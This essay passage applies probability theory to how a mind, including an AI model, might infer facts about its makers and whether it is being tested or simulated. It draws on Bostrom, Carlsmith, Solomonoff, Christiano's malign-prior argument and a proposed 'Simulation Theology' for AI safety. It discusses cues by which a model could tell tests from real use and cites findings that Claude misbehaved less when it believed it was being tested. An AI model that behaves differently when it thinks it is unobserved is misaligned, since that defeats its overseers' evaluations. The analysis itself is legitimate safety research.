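An assistant that feels inclined to say "Company A made me" can treat that inclination as evidence. Suppose models from Company A correctly name it as their maker 95% of the time, while 10% of models from other companies also name Company A because so much has been written about its products. The likelihood ratio is 9.5. If Company A makes one in ten of the models in use, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the posterior odds are 9.5 to 9, or about 51%. Answering the question a hundred times wouldn't improve this estimate, because every answer comes from the same training.

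Writing style is another clue. It differs enough between Claude, GPT and Gemini models that it affected the judges' scores in EvalDetectBench. A model could compare its own prose with published samples from different companies. But if one company trains a model on text from another company's model, the new model may copy that style, and the comparison would point to the wrong company. The company that trained the model could easily settle the question from its own records.

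### Interference from outside

A mind might also learn about its creators by noticing what they do to it. Lem's personoids can tell whether a change came from outside or originated in their own minds. Language models have at best a weak version of this ability. Even at the best settings, the two Claude models in Lindsey's experiments noticed inserted concepts only about 20% of the time.

False alarms, meaning reports of an inserted concept when there is none, also affect how much evidence a detection provides. Suppose someone inserts a concept in 1% of a model's sessions and the model notices 20% of the insertions.

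| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a report | Probability of an insertion after a report | Probability after no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | about 17% | about 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 200 | about 67% | about 0.8% |

A report of an insertion can be strong evidence if false alarms are rare enough, but silence is very weak evidence at either false-alarm rate because the model misses most insertions. The calculation also assumes that the model reacts to the insertion itself. If models only detect that something is odd, as Singh and colleagues suspect, a strange prompt could cause a false alarm when nobody had changed the model's internal states.

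Even a reliable detection wouldn't identify the person responsible. If only the developer can access a model's internal states, an insertion points to the developer or to someone who has broken in. If anyone can download the model, anyone could have made the insertion. Detecting it shows that somebody can alter the model's processing, but not whether they want to study the model, improve it or deceive it.

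A mind may be unable to detect the most important thing its makers do to it. Dobb's team gave the first personoids a core personality, a small vocabulary and rules of grammar. These didn't feel like interference, because the personoids had no earlier state to compare them with. Training also gives a language model the dispositions it would use to judge whether a thought was its own, so an opinion that came from training should seem as much its own as any other. When Lindsey altered a model's earlier processing to match an out-of-place word, the model accepted the word as its own. Operators who edit a mind's memory can remove the evidence of interference altogether.

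### A creator's word

Makers can avoid some of these difficulties by telling a mind where it came from. What they say is evidence to the extent that they would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose that on every real working day, operators tell the office assistant that its colleagues are real. If they also say so on 90% of scripted days, the statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of a real office. If they say so on just 5% of scripted days, the ratio is 20. The wording is the same in both cases, so the assistant needs to know something about the operators' policy on when to say it.

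Honest makers can be wrong, as the mistaken instructions in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents showed. A maker who tells a mind that it is in a test may have good reasons to believe so and still have left a connection to the outside world open.

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence if the maker controls all of them. Five colleagues might each tell the assistant that the office is real. If their statements were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 2⁵ = 32. If a single script generated the statements, and would always generate all five or none, the combined ratio would be only 2. An assistant that treated those statements as independent could become very confident because of one author's decision.

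However, a creator's control is rarely complete in a local setting. The people who wrote most of a model's training data weren't trying to deceive it, and many have no connection to its developer. The developer can remove documents much more easily than it can forge them, because a forged history has to agree with everything else the model has read. A model should therefore trust what many unconnected sources mention more than what it infers from something's absence. This distinction doesn't apply to the personoids, because one experimenter controls everything they could ever consult.

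Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is an unusually detailed example of a creator addressing its creation. Habdank (2026) writes in *A testable framework for AI alignment* that the constitution aims to shape Claude "at the level of identity, character, values, and personality" instead of giving instructions without reasons. Anthropic explains in its announcement that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight at this stage.

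The maker's admission that Claude's training might fail is testimony about both the maker's aims and its abilities. A company that wanted Claude to trust it completely would have had some reason to hide this possibility, so the admission is evidence of candour. The evidence is modest because the admission also helps persuade Claude to accept oversight, which a less candid company would also want.

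The constitution raises a further problem because Anthropic uses it in training. If training on a statement makes a model confident of it whether or not it is true, then the model's confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the statement. The published text is better evidence, since outsiders can read it and compare it with how the company behaves. Anthropic has the same problem in reverse, because it can't check Claude's personality just by asking Claude, which it trained to give the answers. Habdank reports that Anthropic's chief executive still has concerns about models trained on the constitution, because they can behave very differently in different circumstances, and regards studying their internal workings as a way to check whether they have the intended personality.

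A developer could make its statements to a model more informative by promising never to use a certain phrase in tests. If it kept the promise, the phrase would be conclusive evidence of real use. But the model would then recognise many tests by the phrase's absence, and those tests would reveal less about how the model behaves when it thinks the consequences are real. Developers who want realistic tests therefore have a reason not to make such a promise, even if they want their models to trust them.

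### Simulation Theology

A mind's creators could also teach it that they have a creator themselves. Habdank proposes teaching AI systems "Simulation Theology", a worldview in which our universe is a simulation run by a "Higher-Level Optimizer". Engineers train robots by running many simulated copies and using their combined experience to improve one shared network. In this worldview, the optimizer does the same with humans. Each human life is supposedly one training episode, and the resulting network will eventually do useful work in the optimizer's own world.

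The doctrine is meant to give an AI three reasons to protect people. The first is that the world exists for humanity. The second is that the AI's survival depends on humanity's, because the optimizer would have no use for a simulation without people and would end it. The third is that the optimizer sees everything, so deception can't succeed.

Other details come from the analogy with robots. Habdank assumes that the training is "on-policy", meaning the network learns only from actions it chose itself. An AI can't take humanity's place, because the network in training didn't choose the AI's actions. Coercing people spoils the data, because their actions then reflect someone else's choices. Making everyone alike is also harmful, because repeated experience teaches the network little.

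Habdank presents all this as a hypothesis about how to make AI safer, not as a claim about reality, and describes the doctrine's tenets as postulates chosen to meet safety requirements. The proposed experiments would test the belief's effect on behaviour by checking whether the three reasons together improve it more reliably than any one of them alone. If they do, the result would still have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the optimizer's existence, because models that hold the belief would behave equally well whether or not the optimizer existed.

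Believing that it is in a test or simulation may affect how an AI behaves. Habdank cites stress tests in which Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real, and experiments in which awareness of evaluation caused fewer covert actions. But belief in a simulation doesn't automatically make anyone kinder, because the effect depends on what the believer thinks the simulation is for. Habdank notes that the economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today and care less about others.

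That is the doctrine's weakest part by Sober's standard. Robot training is good evidence about what engineers in our world want from simulations, but applying it to the optimizer requires assuming that the optimizer has similar needs. Turchin and colleagues' list of possible makers includes some who want to study the origin of advanced AI. In such a simulation, the AI would be the main subject and humanity would be part of the background. Both purposes could produce the same history up to now, but an AI would draw very different conclusions from each about whose survival matters to the simulators.

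Habdank insists that an engineered worldview must be public and contradict nothing known about reality. Because it is public, an AI could read the proposal and learn that someone chose the worldview for its effects. The AI should then recognise that it would have been taught the same thing if there were no undetectable creator, so its own conviction is no evidence for one. Belief in such a creator contradicts nothing known about reality, but neither do rival beliefs. Habdank acknowledges that a model might comply with the worldview without believing it, and proposes to measure how receptive models are.

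ADAN 300 would reject the approach for a different reason. He thinks it is a mistake to base good conduct on rewards and punishments from a creator who may not exist, when the people one could harm certainly exist. An AI that shared his view would not need the optimizer. The doctrine is meant for an AI that might not share it, and that AI would also have the most to gain from asking whether anyone was watching.

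## Prior probability when observations are silent

No observation can change the odds between a perfect simulation and its unsimulated counterpart, so a mind that wonders which one it is in needs a reason for choosing one prior over another. It might count simulated and unsimulated minds, or ask which hypothesis is simpler.

### Bostrom's count

Bostrom's 2003 paper is the best-known attempt to get a probability by counting. It starts from the ordinary scientific picture of the world and argues as follows:

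1. A computer running the right program could have conscious experiences like ours.
2. A posthuman civilisation could afford an enormous number of ancestor simulations, which are simulations of people like its own forebears. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10³⁶. One such computer could therefore simulate a million human histories every second.
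3. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people like us who are simulated is then f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1).
4. If a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no information about whether we are among them, our probability of being simulated should be x. Bostrom calls this the bland indifference principle.
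5. Since N is enormous, at least one of three claims is true. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

In the formula, f_P f_I N is the average number of simulated histories per real history, and the 1 in the denominator represents the real history. The formula assumes that both kinds of history contain the same number of people on average.

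Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million. There are then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for each real one, and f_sim is 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%. If only one civilisation in a billion ever runs simulations, and it also runs a million, f_sim is about 0.1%. Someone who gives the first case a probability of 30% and the second 70% should take the weighted average, which puts the probability that we are simulated at about 30%. The argument therefore doesn't show that we are simulated, because it leaves open how likely each case is.

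Chalmers uses the term "sim blockers" for anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering the rest. He argues that even a sceptic such as Godfrey-Smith should allow a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and a 10% chance that unsimulated people would create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which Chalmers thinks is enough to take the simulation hypothesis seriously.

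The indifference principle turns a fraction into a probability. In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that particular information about oneself should override general proportions. For example, a woman who knows that 90% of people are right-handed, but sees that she writes with her left hand, shouldn't give herself a 90% chance of being right-handed. Bostrom restricts his principle to people who have no such information, so the dispute is about whether we have such information.

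### The bookshelf objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that we seem to have a great deal of evidence that simulated people would lack. Nobody in the distant future will know exactly which books are on his shelf today, so any simulation of our century will presumably give its inhabitants different books. If he draws a map of the world, starting with his own room, and adds a billion simulated people in its future, he can still locate himself on it, because none of them sees his shelf. The number of simulated people then seems irrelevant to whether he is one, just as it would if they were all squids.

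Carlsmith doesn't trust this reasoning and gives another example to show why. A scientist in a white room is about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with exactly the scientist's present experiences. It seems right for the scientist to be about 90% confident of being one of the nine. Now suppose the equipment can't copy the random specks of light in a person's visual field, so each simulated person sees different specks. It would be absurd for the scientist to notice one speck and become certain of being unsimulated, because the nine simulated people could reason the same way about their own specks and would all be wrong.

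His solution is to compare possible worlds before anyone has observed anything. Take ten possible worlds, each with one unsimulated version of the 21st century and nine simulated ones. In one world the bookshelf is in the unsimulated version, and in each of the others it is in a different simulated version. Nothing about the books makes one place more likely than another, so each world should get the same prior. Seeing the books doesn't favour any world, since all ten contain them. The probability that the shelf is in the unsimulated version is therefore 1/10.

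More generally, if there are N simulated versions, and a mind thinks its observations are k times as likely to belong to the unsimulated version as to any particular simulated one, then

P(unsimulated) = k / (k + N)

With k = 10 and N = 1,000, this is about 1%.

This repairs the argument, but makes it depend on a judgement that certain possible worlds deserve similar priors rather than on a simple count. Such judgements can conflict. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than six inches. If every face area is equally likely, a quarter do, and if every volume is equally likely, an eighth do. Each assumption treats the possibilities evenly, and the description of the factory gives no reason to prefer one assumption over the others.

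A large number of simulations can also outweigh almost any evidence. Suppose science showed that simulating a mind was impossible. A world with a vast number of simulations, all containing the same misleading science, could still be more probable than a world without them, unless its prior was vastly smaller. Carlsmith is wary of the argument for this reason. A mind can avoid the conclusion by giving much lower priors to worlds with far more inhabitants, but it needs a reason to do so.

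The repaired argument rules out being confident both that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones and that we are unsimulated. Someone who believed both could conclude either that we are simulated or that there are few simulations after all.

### Small and brief simulations

Bostrom counts simulations of whole histories, but a simulator might prefer one that needs less computation. Schwitzgebel asks how confident we should be that a simulation containing us would include most of what we care about, with a long past, a long future and billions of people. If we may be in a simulation of one city or one afternoon, many of our beliefs about distant places and past events may be false.

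Besides the problem of generating detailed memories, Chalmers points out that a tiny simulation contains one person, or a few at most, while a large one contains billions. Even if there were a million tiny simulations for each large one, about a thousand times as many simulated people would live in the large ones as in the tiny ones. Schwitzgebel replies that the resources needed to run a simulation matter a great deal. Chalmers answers that the million-to-one ratio already allows for this, and that most simulated people would live in large simulations as long as the ratio is below about a billion to one. He is still tentative, and leaves at least a one in ten chance that, if we are simulated, the simulation is small.

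Chalmers's reply is less reassuring for an AI because it depends on comparing the number of minds in each kind of simulation. Developers already run many small simulations, in the form of short tests that contain one AI and nobody else, whereas simulations of a whole world full of AIs are hypothetical.

### Counting copies of an AI

An AI's makers can record how they use it, so the numbers of tests and real sessions needn't be guesses. Suppose that in one week a company runs 300 tests and 10,000 real sessions with the same model, and that all of them open with the same message. When they read that message, 10,300 copies have identical observations. A copy that knows these figures should assign a probability of 300 / 10,300, or about 3%, to being in a test.

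The count has to match the moment when the AI asks the question. Suppose every test lasts 200 steps and every real session lasts 5. Tests then account for 60,000 of the 110,000 steps, or about 55%. A copy that doesn't know which step it is at could reasonably use that figure. One that knows it is at step 1 should use 3%, and one that knows it is at step 6 should be certain it is in a test.

An AI has incomplete records of how often its sessions are tests. Before a model's release, nearly all its sessions are training or tests. Afterwards, real users may far outnumber testers. Training usually ends before anyone can know that ratio, so the model must estimate it from how earlier models were used or rely on what its operators say. Averages can also mislead a model about a particular conversation. If operators replay one conversation nine times, nine of the ten copies that read it are in a replay,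 even if replays are rare overall.

These counts provide a prior only for local simulations, since the company's records would be the same if the whole universe were simulated.

### Solomonoff's prior

Without a population to count, a mind can instead give higher priors to simpler hypotheses. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make this precise. Treat everything the mind observes as a string of bits, and treat each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs such strings. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs that output it:

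M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit after 0101, the mind compares M(01010) with M(01011).

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so five extra bits divide it by 2⁵ = 32. If a 100-bit program and a 105-bit program always give the same output, no observation can distinguish them, and the odds stay at 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. If these are the only candidates, the shorter program has a probability of about 97%.

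Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why a weighted mixture of this kind predicts well. The mixture assigns every string at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that any ℓ-bit hypothesis assigns it. If a predictor's loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to each bit that occurred, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any ℓ-bit hypothesis by at most ℓ bits, on sequences of any length.

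Under this prior, the extra bits needed to describe a host count against a simulation hypothesis only if it describes the host in detail. A program that computes only the physics we observe leaves open whether a computer outside our universe runs it. A world with a host is also not always more complicated to describe, since inhabitants who build complicated simulations could evolve in a very simple universe.

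The lengths also depend on the programming language. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Long programs become much longer, unless they use a short command that passes ordinary Python code to an interpreter. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program. But that number can easily exceed five bits, so an advantage of 32 to 1 in one language may become a disadvantage in another.

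Another problem is that no computer can calculate the prior exactly. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that some computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence. We could run it at each step and choose as the next bit one that it considered no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never learn it.

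Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach does not provide a universal predictor. Even the uncomputable mixture is reliable only if a computable process generates the observations, which is a substantial assumption about nature. Solomonoff's prior is therefore one precise way to prefer simplicity, but it doesn't prove that the world is simple.

### Christiano's argument

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior might be "malign", meaning that beings in other universes could use it to influence whoever relied on it. The argument runs as follows:

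1. Some very short programs compute entire universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
2. These beings discover that their universe has simple laws. They realise that programs which compute their universe and read off the contents of some easily described place have considerable weight in the prior.
3. They simulate other universes and look for people who are using the prior to make important decisions.
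4. At the easily described place, they write down exactly what those people have observed so far, followed by a false continuation that would lead to a decision they prefer.
5. The program that reads this place has predicted every past observation correctly. If it is short enough, it dominates the next prediction.

Observations can't count against this program until the false continuation begins, as with any hypothesis that differs from its rivals only in its later predictions. An instruction to start deceiving would make the program longer than an honest one, but Xu argues that the program needs no such instruction, because the beings decide to deceive after the program has produced them.

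The honest program has to describe our universe and then locate one particular observer's sensors in it, which may take many bits. The beings work out both for themselves, and they can ignore observers whose decisions don't matter. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases gives their predictions an advantage of a factor between 10⁹ and 10¹², or about 30 to 40 bits.

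Their universe may have a short description. Xu estimates that it would take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify the Game of Life, along with a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading the output. By contrast, the observations of someone making an important decision with the prior would contain at least a megabyte of information. These figures are guesses, and the length of the starting pattern is especially uncertain because nobody has found one that produces intelligent life.

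### Critics and changes of mind

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the beings couldn't carry out the plan. They live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and computing a whole universe is extremely slow. So although the beings can influence the exact prior, they can't work out which influence they want, and they can't influence the approximations that they can understand.

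One commenter replies that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government will choose between them, and can exploit this without building a copy of it. Approximate reasoning is enough in that case, but the reply doesn't show that it is enough here, where the beings must reproduce somebody's observations bit by bit to have any influence.

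In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, another sceptic describes partly changing sides after conversations at a conference on the theory of AI agents. The sceptic had thought that if a good prior gave serious weight to manipulative simulators, then we should too, so the prior would not be mistaken. But Solomonoff's method does not assume that an intelligent being is using it. It allows for observations from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to locate them in a brain or a robot. The manipulators' hypothesis can avoid some of these extra bits, because manipulators care only about decision-makers. The method may therefore give simulators more weight than they deserve.

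The same post quotes an estimate by the computer engineer Wei Dai, in which the manipulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and its inhabitants run a trillion physical replicas of our world. Describing our universe's starting state and our place in it may take about as many bits as describing theirs and the place of one replica. If so, each replica gets about the same weight as the real world, and together the replicas outweigh it by a trillion to one. The program for the real world would have to be about 40 bits shorter than the program for any one replica to offset this.

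The former sceptic still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, life would have to evolve quickly in a simple universe, and its descendants would need vast computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. The hypothesis that they interfere also loses probability whenever an important moment passes without interference. The post compares the argument for a malign prior to saying that, because it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, a thinking creator who cares about thinking beings probably made the world.

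Sterkenburg's bound on total loss offers only limited protection against manipulation. Suppose the honest program is 100 bits long. The mixture can lose at most 100 bits more than that program, but it could lose all 100 on ten predictions by giving the truth a probability of about one in a thousand each time. Manipulators would need only one of those ten predictions to bear on an important decision.

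*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* restates the argument without Solomonoff's prior. Humans ask a truthful AI whether their president will later approve of fighting an alien civilisation or of giving in to it. The AI reasons that simulating only an AI making this prediction takes little compute, so it is probably in such a simulation. It also reasons that the simulators favour the aliens and will show it an approving president only if it advises giving in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, and the real humans hand over territory instead of fighting a war they would very probably have won.

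A farmer whose land goes to the aliens could correctly disagree with the AI about the odds that they are in a simulation. A simulation of the AI that used little compute wouldn't include the farmer's life in any detail, so the farmer has good reason to think he isn't in one. The AI can't rely on this reason, because it knows the farmer only through its inputs. Two minds with the same public information can therefore reasonably have different priors about being simulated.

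### Universes without a uniform measure

Wolpert doubts that probabilities of this kind have a clear meaning. He says that papers on the simulation hypothesis often assume we can treat all universes as equally likely. But the universes in his framework form an infinite list, and no probability distribution can give every item on an infinite list the same probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were any larger number. Wolpert also reports a proof that a fair-coin measure, the kind behind Solomonoff's weights, is impossible for universes that meet certain natural restrictions.

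The first result rules out equal weights over an infinite list of universes, but it allows unequal ones. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Any such distribution favours some universes over others, so a mind has to defend whatever ranking it chooses.

Bostrom's argument isn't directly affected, because it spreads probability evenly over the people in a population, not over all possible universes. But it has a similar problem if the population is infinite. Suppose infinitely many people are simulated and infinitely many are not. If we list the two kinds alternately, half of any long stretch of the list is simulated. If we instead list nine simulated people after each unsimulated one, the fraction is nine tenths, although the list contains the same people.

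Wolpert also complains that nobody can check these probabilities. Forecasters can check theirs with a scoring rule. A common one sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose operators use a perfect script on 20% of an assistant's days. An assistant that always gives the script a probability of 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. One that always says 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. The assistant can't tell the days apart, but the operators can score its answers because they know which days were scripted. We know of nobody who has a similar record for a global simulation.

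Wolpert considers the reply that such a probability is merely a degree of belief, but he finds it hard to see what a degree of belief means without a decision that depends on it and a way to measure how bad it would be to be wrong. If being in a simulation would change what it is best to do, his objection is much weaker.

### Acting on an untestable hypothesis

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argues that it would. A decision should take account of its results in every world one might be in, weighted by the probability of each:

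value of an action = P(simulated) × value if simulated + P(unsimulated) × value if unsimulated

A hypothesis can affect the best choice even if no observation can change its probability. Suppose that saving money costs 1 unit now and will be worth 3 later, unless the world is a simulation that ends first. Saving is worthwhile if the probability of such an ending is below two thirds. A risk smaller than that makes saving less attractive than it would be with no risk, but doesn't change the decision.

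Hanson's example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one guest from the future can attend. Simulated guests who wanted to live longer should keep everyone entertained and discourage people from leaving. They would have little reason to save for retirement, or to help the poor in a distant country that the simulation doesn't contain. We can't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks we can draw general conclusions from the reasons people have for making simulations today. He concludes that we should, among other things, be entertaining, take part in important events and keep famous people interested in us.

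New Scientist (2002) contrasted Hanson's advice with Bostrom's view that anyone who changed their life because of the argument "would be a mad loony". Hal Finney, in an exchange with Hanson (2001), objected that the advice depends too heavily on what the simulators want. In another exchange with Hanson, Mark Walker described a case where the advice could backfire. If experimenters want to study people who don't suspect a simulation, and end any simulation whose inhabitants become suspicious, we should behave as if we weren't in one.

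Opposite hypotheses about what the simulators want may cancel out. Suppose a mind gives a probability of 0.1 to being in a simulation whose makers reward or punish drama. If dramatic behaviour is equally likely to gain or lose it 10 units, the expected effect is zero. If the chance of reward is 60% and the chance of punishment is 40%, the expected effect is 0.1 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 0.2 units, which ordinary reasons for being quiet could easily outweigh. Hanson likewise says that his conclusions hold only to the extent that the possible simulations push decisions in the same direction on average.

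Xu discusses the same objection to Christiano's argument, that manipulators with opposite aims might cancel each other out. He replies that a universe's weight falls so quickly with its complexity that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Hanson has no comparably precise way to rank simulators and relies on an analogy with people today. His advice to live more for the present is less vulnerable to cancellation than his advice to be entertaining, because a simulation can end early whatever its makers want.

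For someone who cares mainly about doing good on a large scale, the difference in stakes may matter more than the simulators' wishes. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that such a person should act roughly as if unsimulated, even if a simulation is more likely, because decisions in an unsimulated world can affect far more. Its author thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks from the simulators will appear in the sky, but wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the winnings would be nearly worthless in a simulation that was about to end. This reasoning doesn't apply in the same way to someone who mainly wants to survive, one of the ordinary human preferences Hanson assumes.

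The office assistant can use the same calculation. Suppose it is 95% sure that a perfect script sends its messages, and a colleague asks it to delete a shared folder. Suppose also that one such request in ten is a mistake, and that a mistaken deletion would lose a real office 1,000 units and a scripted one nothing. Asking for confirmation loses 1 unit in either case. Deleting without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5 units, so the assistant should ask. Deleting without asking would be better only if the assistant were more than 99% sure of the script.

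## What an untestable hypothesis is worth

An assistant can decide sensibly what to do about a shared folder without learning whether a perfect script sends the messages it receives. Its operators know, so there is a fact it can be right or wrong about. If the entire universe is a perfect simulation, nobody inside it could find out, and some philosophers doubt that the question is then about anything.

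Some critics call the hypothesis meaningless, and so neither true nor false. Others call it meaningful but unscientific. Chalmers argues that a perfectly simulated world is, for most purposes, no different from an unsimulated one. A fourth view is that the hypothesis is true or false like any other, but nothing supports it. The choice between these views has practical consequences. For example, a meaningless sentence can't have a probability, but an unsupported hypothesis can have one large enough to affect a decision.

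### The verification principle

The philosopher A. J. Ayer popularised the charge of meaninglessness in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Under his verification principle, a sentence is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition, or if some possible observation would help to decide whether it is true. The observation doesn't have to be practical. In 1936 nobody could see the far side of the moon, but "There are mountains on the far side of the moon" was meaningful because people knew what they would have to look for. Ayer thought philosophers who dismissed the world of the senses as mere appearance were talking nonsense, because no experience could bear on their claim.

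A perfect simulation and its unsimulated counterpart give every history the same probability, so no observation made from inside could help decide between them. The argument for calling the dispute empty is that people learn what "raining" means partly by learning what to expect when it rains. If two people expect the same things in all circumstances, it is hard to say what one of them believes that the other doesn't.

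O. K. Bouwsma made a similar point with a story in *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949), which the blogger chadarhodes (2019) retells. An evil genius turns the whole world into paper, but a young man called Tom notices because he knows how paper differs from the real thing. The genius then creates an illusory world that looks, feels and smells exactly like the real one. When he tells Tom that his flowers are an illusion, Tom replies that he has seen illusory flowers in a mirror and that these are different. The genius can detect the illusion only with a sense that Tom lacks. Bouwsma concludes that Tom isn't deceived in any ordinary sense of the word.

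Bouwsma is persuasive about words such as "illusion", which people learn by contrast with the real thing. But a deception is still a deception even if its victim can't detect it. If the operators use a perfect script to tell the office assistant that Thursday's meeting will go ahead, they still know there is no meeting. Similarly, the genius knows something that Tom doesn't. The simulation hypothesis can also be stated without the word "illusion", since it is a claim about what produces the world.

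The verification principle appears to fail its own test, because it isn't true by definition and no observation seems to bear on it. Ayer could reply that it is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", but then his opponents can reject it.

The principle is also surprisingly hard to make precise. Ayer's first attempt counted a sentence as meaningful if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises didn't imply alone. Any sentence can pass this test. For example, "The simulators are lazy" and the premise "If the simulators are lazy, the lift will be late" together imply that the lift will be late, which the premise alone doesn't. Ayer tightened the rule in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version still counted almost every sentence as meaningful. Sober's requirement of independent support for auxiliary assumptions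 blocks the trick with the lift, but it is a condition for testing a hypothesis, not for understanding it.

### The invisible gardener

Antony Flew applied a related challenge to creators in *Theology and Falsification* (1950), using a parable adapted from John Wisdom. Two explorers find a jungle clearing with flowers and weeds. One believes a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nobody cries out, the wires never move and the dogs never bark. The believer insists that the gardener is invisible, has no scent, makes no sound and doesn't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

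Flew complains that a definite claim can lose its content one qualification at a time. To assert something is to deny that things are otherwise, so a believer who won't let anything count against the gardener's existence may no longer be asserting anything.

The parable shows that the believer's confidence should fall, but not that the final claim is meaningless. Suppose the believer starts with a 50% probability that there is a gardener, made up of 45 percentage points for gardeners whom the fence or the dogs would certainly catch and 5 for undetectable ones. A silent night rules out the first group, leaving 5 points for a gardener against 50 for no gardener, so the probability of a gardener falls to 5/55, or about 9%. The believer's mistake is to act as if it were still 50%. An undetectable gardener was always possible, and giving the claim even a low probability treats it as meaningful.

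John Hick replied to this kind of challenge in *Theology and Verification* (1960) with a story about two travellers on the same road. One believes it leads to a Celestial City, and the other believes it leads nowhere. They expect the same things along the way, but if there is a city, both will know once they turn the last corner. Hick had life after death in mind. If believers are right, they will eventually find out, but if death is the end, nobody will be left to discover they were wrong. He compared this with the claim that three sevens occur in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. Finding them would prove the claim, but no finite number of digits without them could refute it.

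In a simulated version of Hick's road, the simulators move people to the outside world when they die and explain everything. This hypothesis satisfies Ayer's principle, since the explanation would be an observation in its favour. But the simulation isn't quite perfect, because people in an unsimulated world would never receive the explanation. Hick's reply therefore works for simulations that are perfect until some final moment, but not for those that never reveal themselves.

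### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. Unlike Ayer's criterion, this marks the limits of science, not of meaning. One of Popper's examples was the claim that some Latin formula cures every disease if pronounced correctly. Nobody could refute this by trying formulas, so it isn't scientific, but everybody understands it. Popper also thought that untestable ideas could be useful. Atomism, for example, was metaphysics for two thousand years before anyone could test it.

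*Pancomputationalism* (2025) treats the two criteria as one when it discusses the claim that everything is a computer. Someone who makes this claim can't explain it by pointing to some things that are computers and others that aren't, so they must say under what conditions something would not be a computer. If they can't, the claim fails Popper's test and risks having no meaning. Asking for a contrast is reasonable, but Popper himself held that a claim can fail his test and still have meaning. The simulation hypothesis also has a contrast, since we can point to both scripted offices and real ones.

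Scientists dismiss the simulation hypothesis for different reasons. Hossenfelder has called it pseudoscience, mainly because its supporters haven't provided the algorithm it would need, so a working algorithm would answer her objection. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether he could hope to learn more about the hypothesis by examining the world. If not, he will put it far down his list of worries. If so, he wants to hear the evidence. He would change his mind if the Windows error screen appeared across the sky, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

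Aaronson thinks science could at most establish whether a computer could simulate the final laws of physics. He thinks one probably could, but notes that even a negative answer wouldn't rule out a host with uncomputable physics. He also doubts that computers have added anything to the question. Long before anyone wrote a program, theologians were discussing whether an undetectable creator should change how people live.

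In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) writes that certain observations would be clear evidence of a simulation, such as a pop-up window in which the simulators announced it, or being taken up to the level of reality where they live. He attributes reports of glitches to hallucination, faulty memory, fraud and the like, and thinks that advanced simulators could easily prevent anyone from noticing a real glitch.

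Bostrom's simulation hypothesis is awkward by Popper's standard of falsifiability. A pop-up window would confirm it, but the absence of one wouldn't refute it. If the simulators would hide any glitches, then failing to find glitches is barely evidence against them. The hypothesis is close to Popper's example of a Latin formula, which someone might discover but no failed search could rule out.

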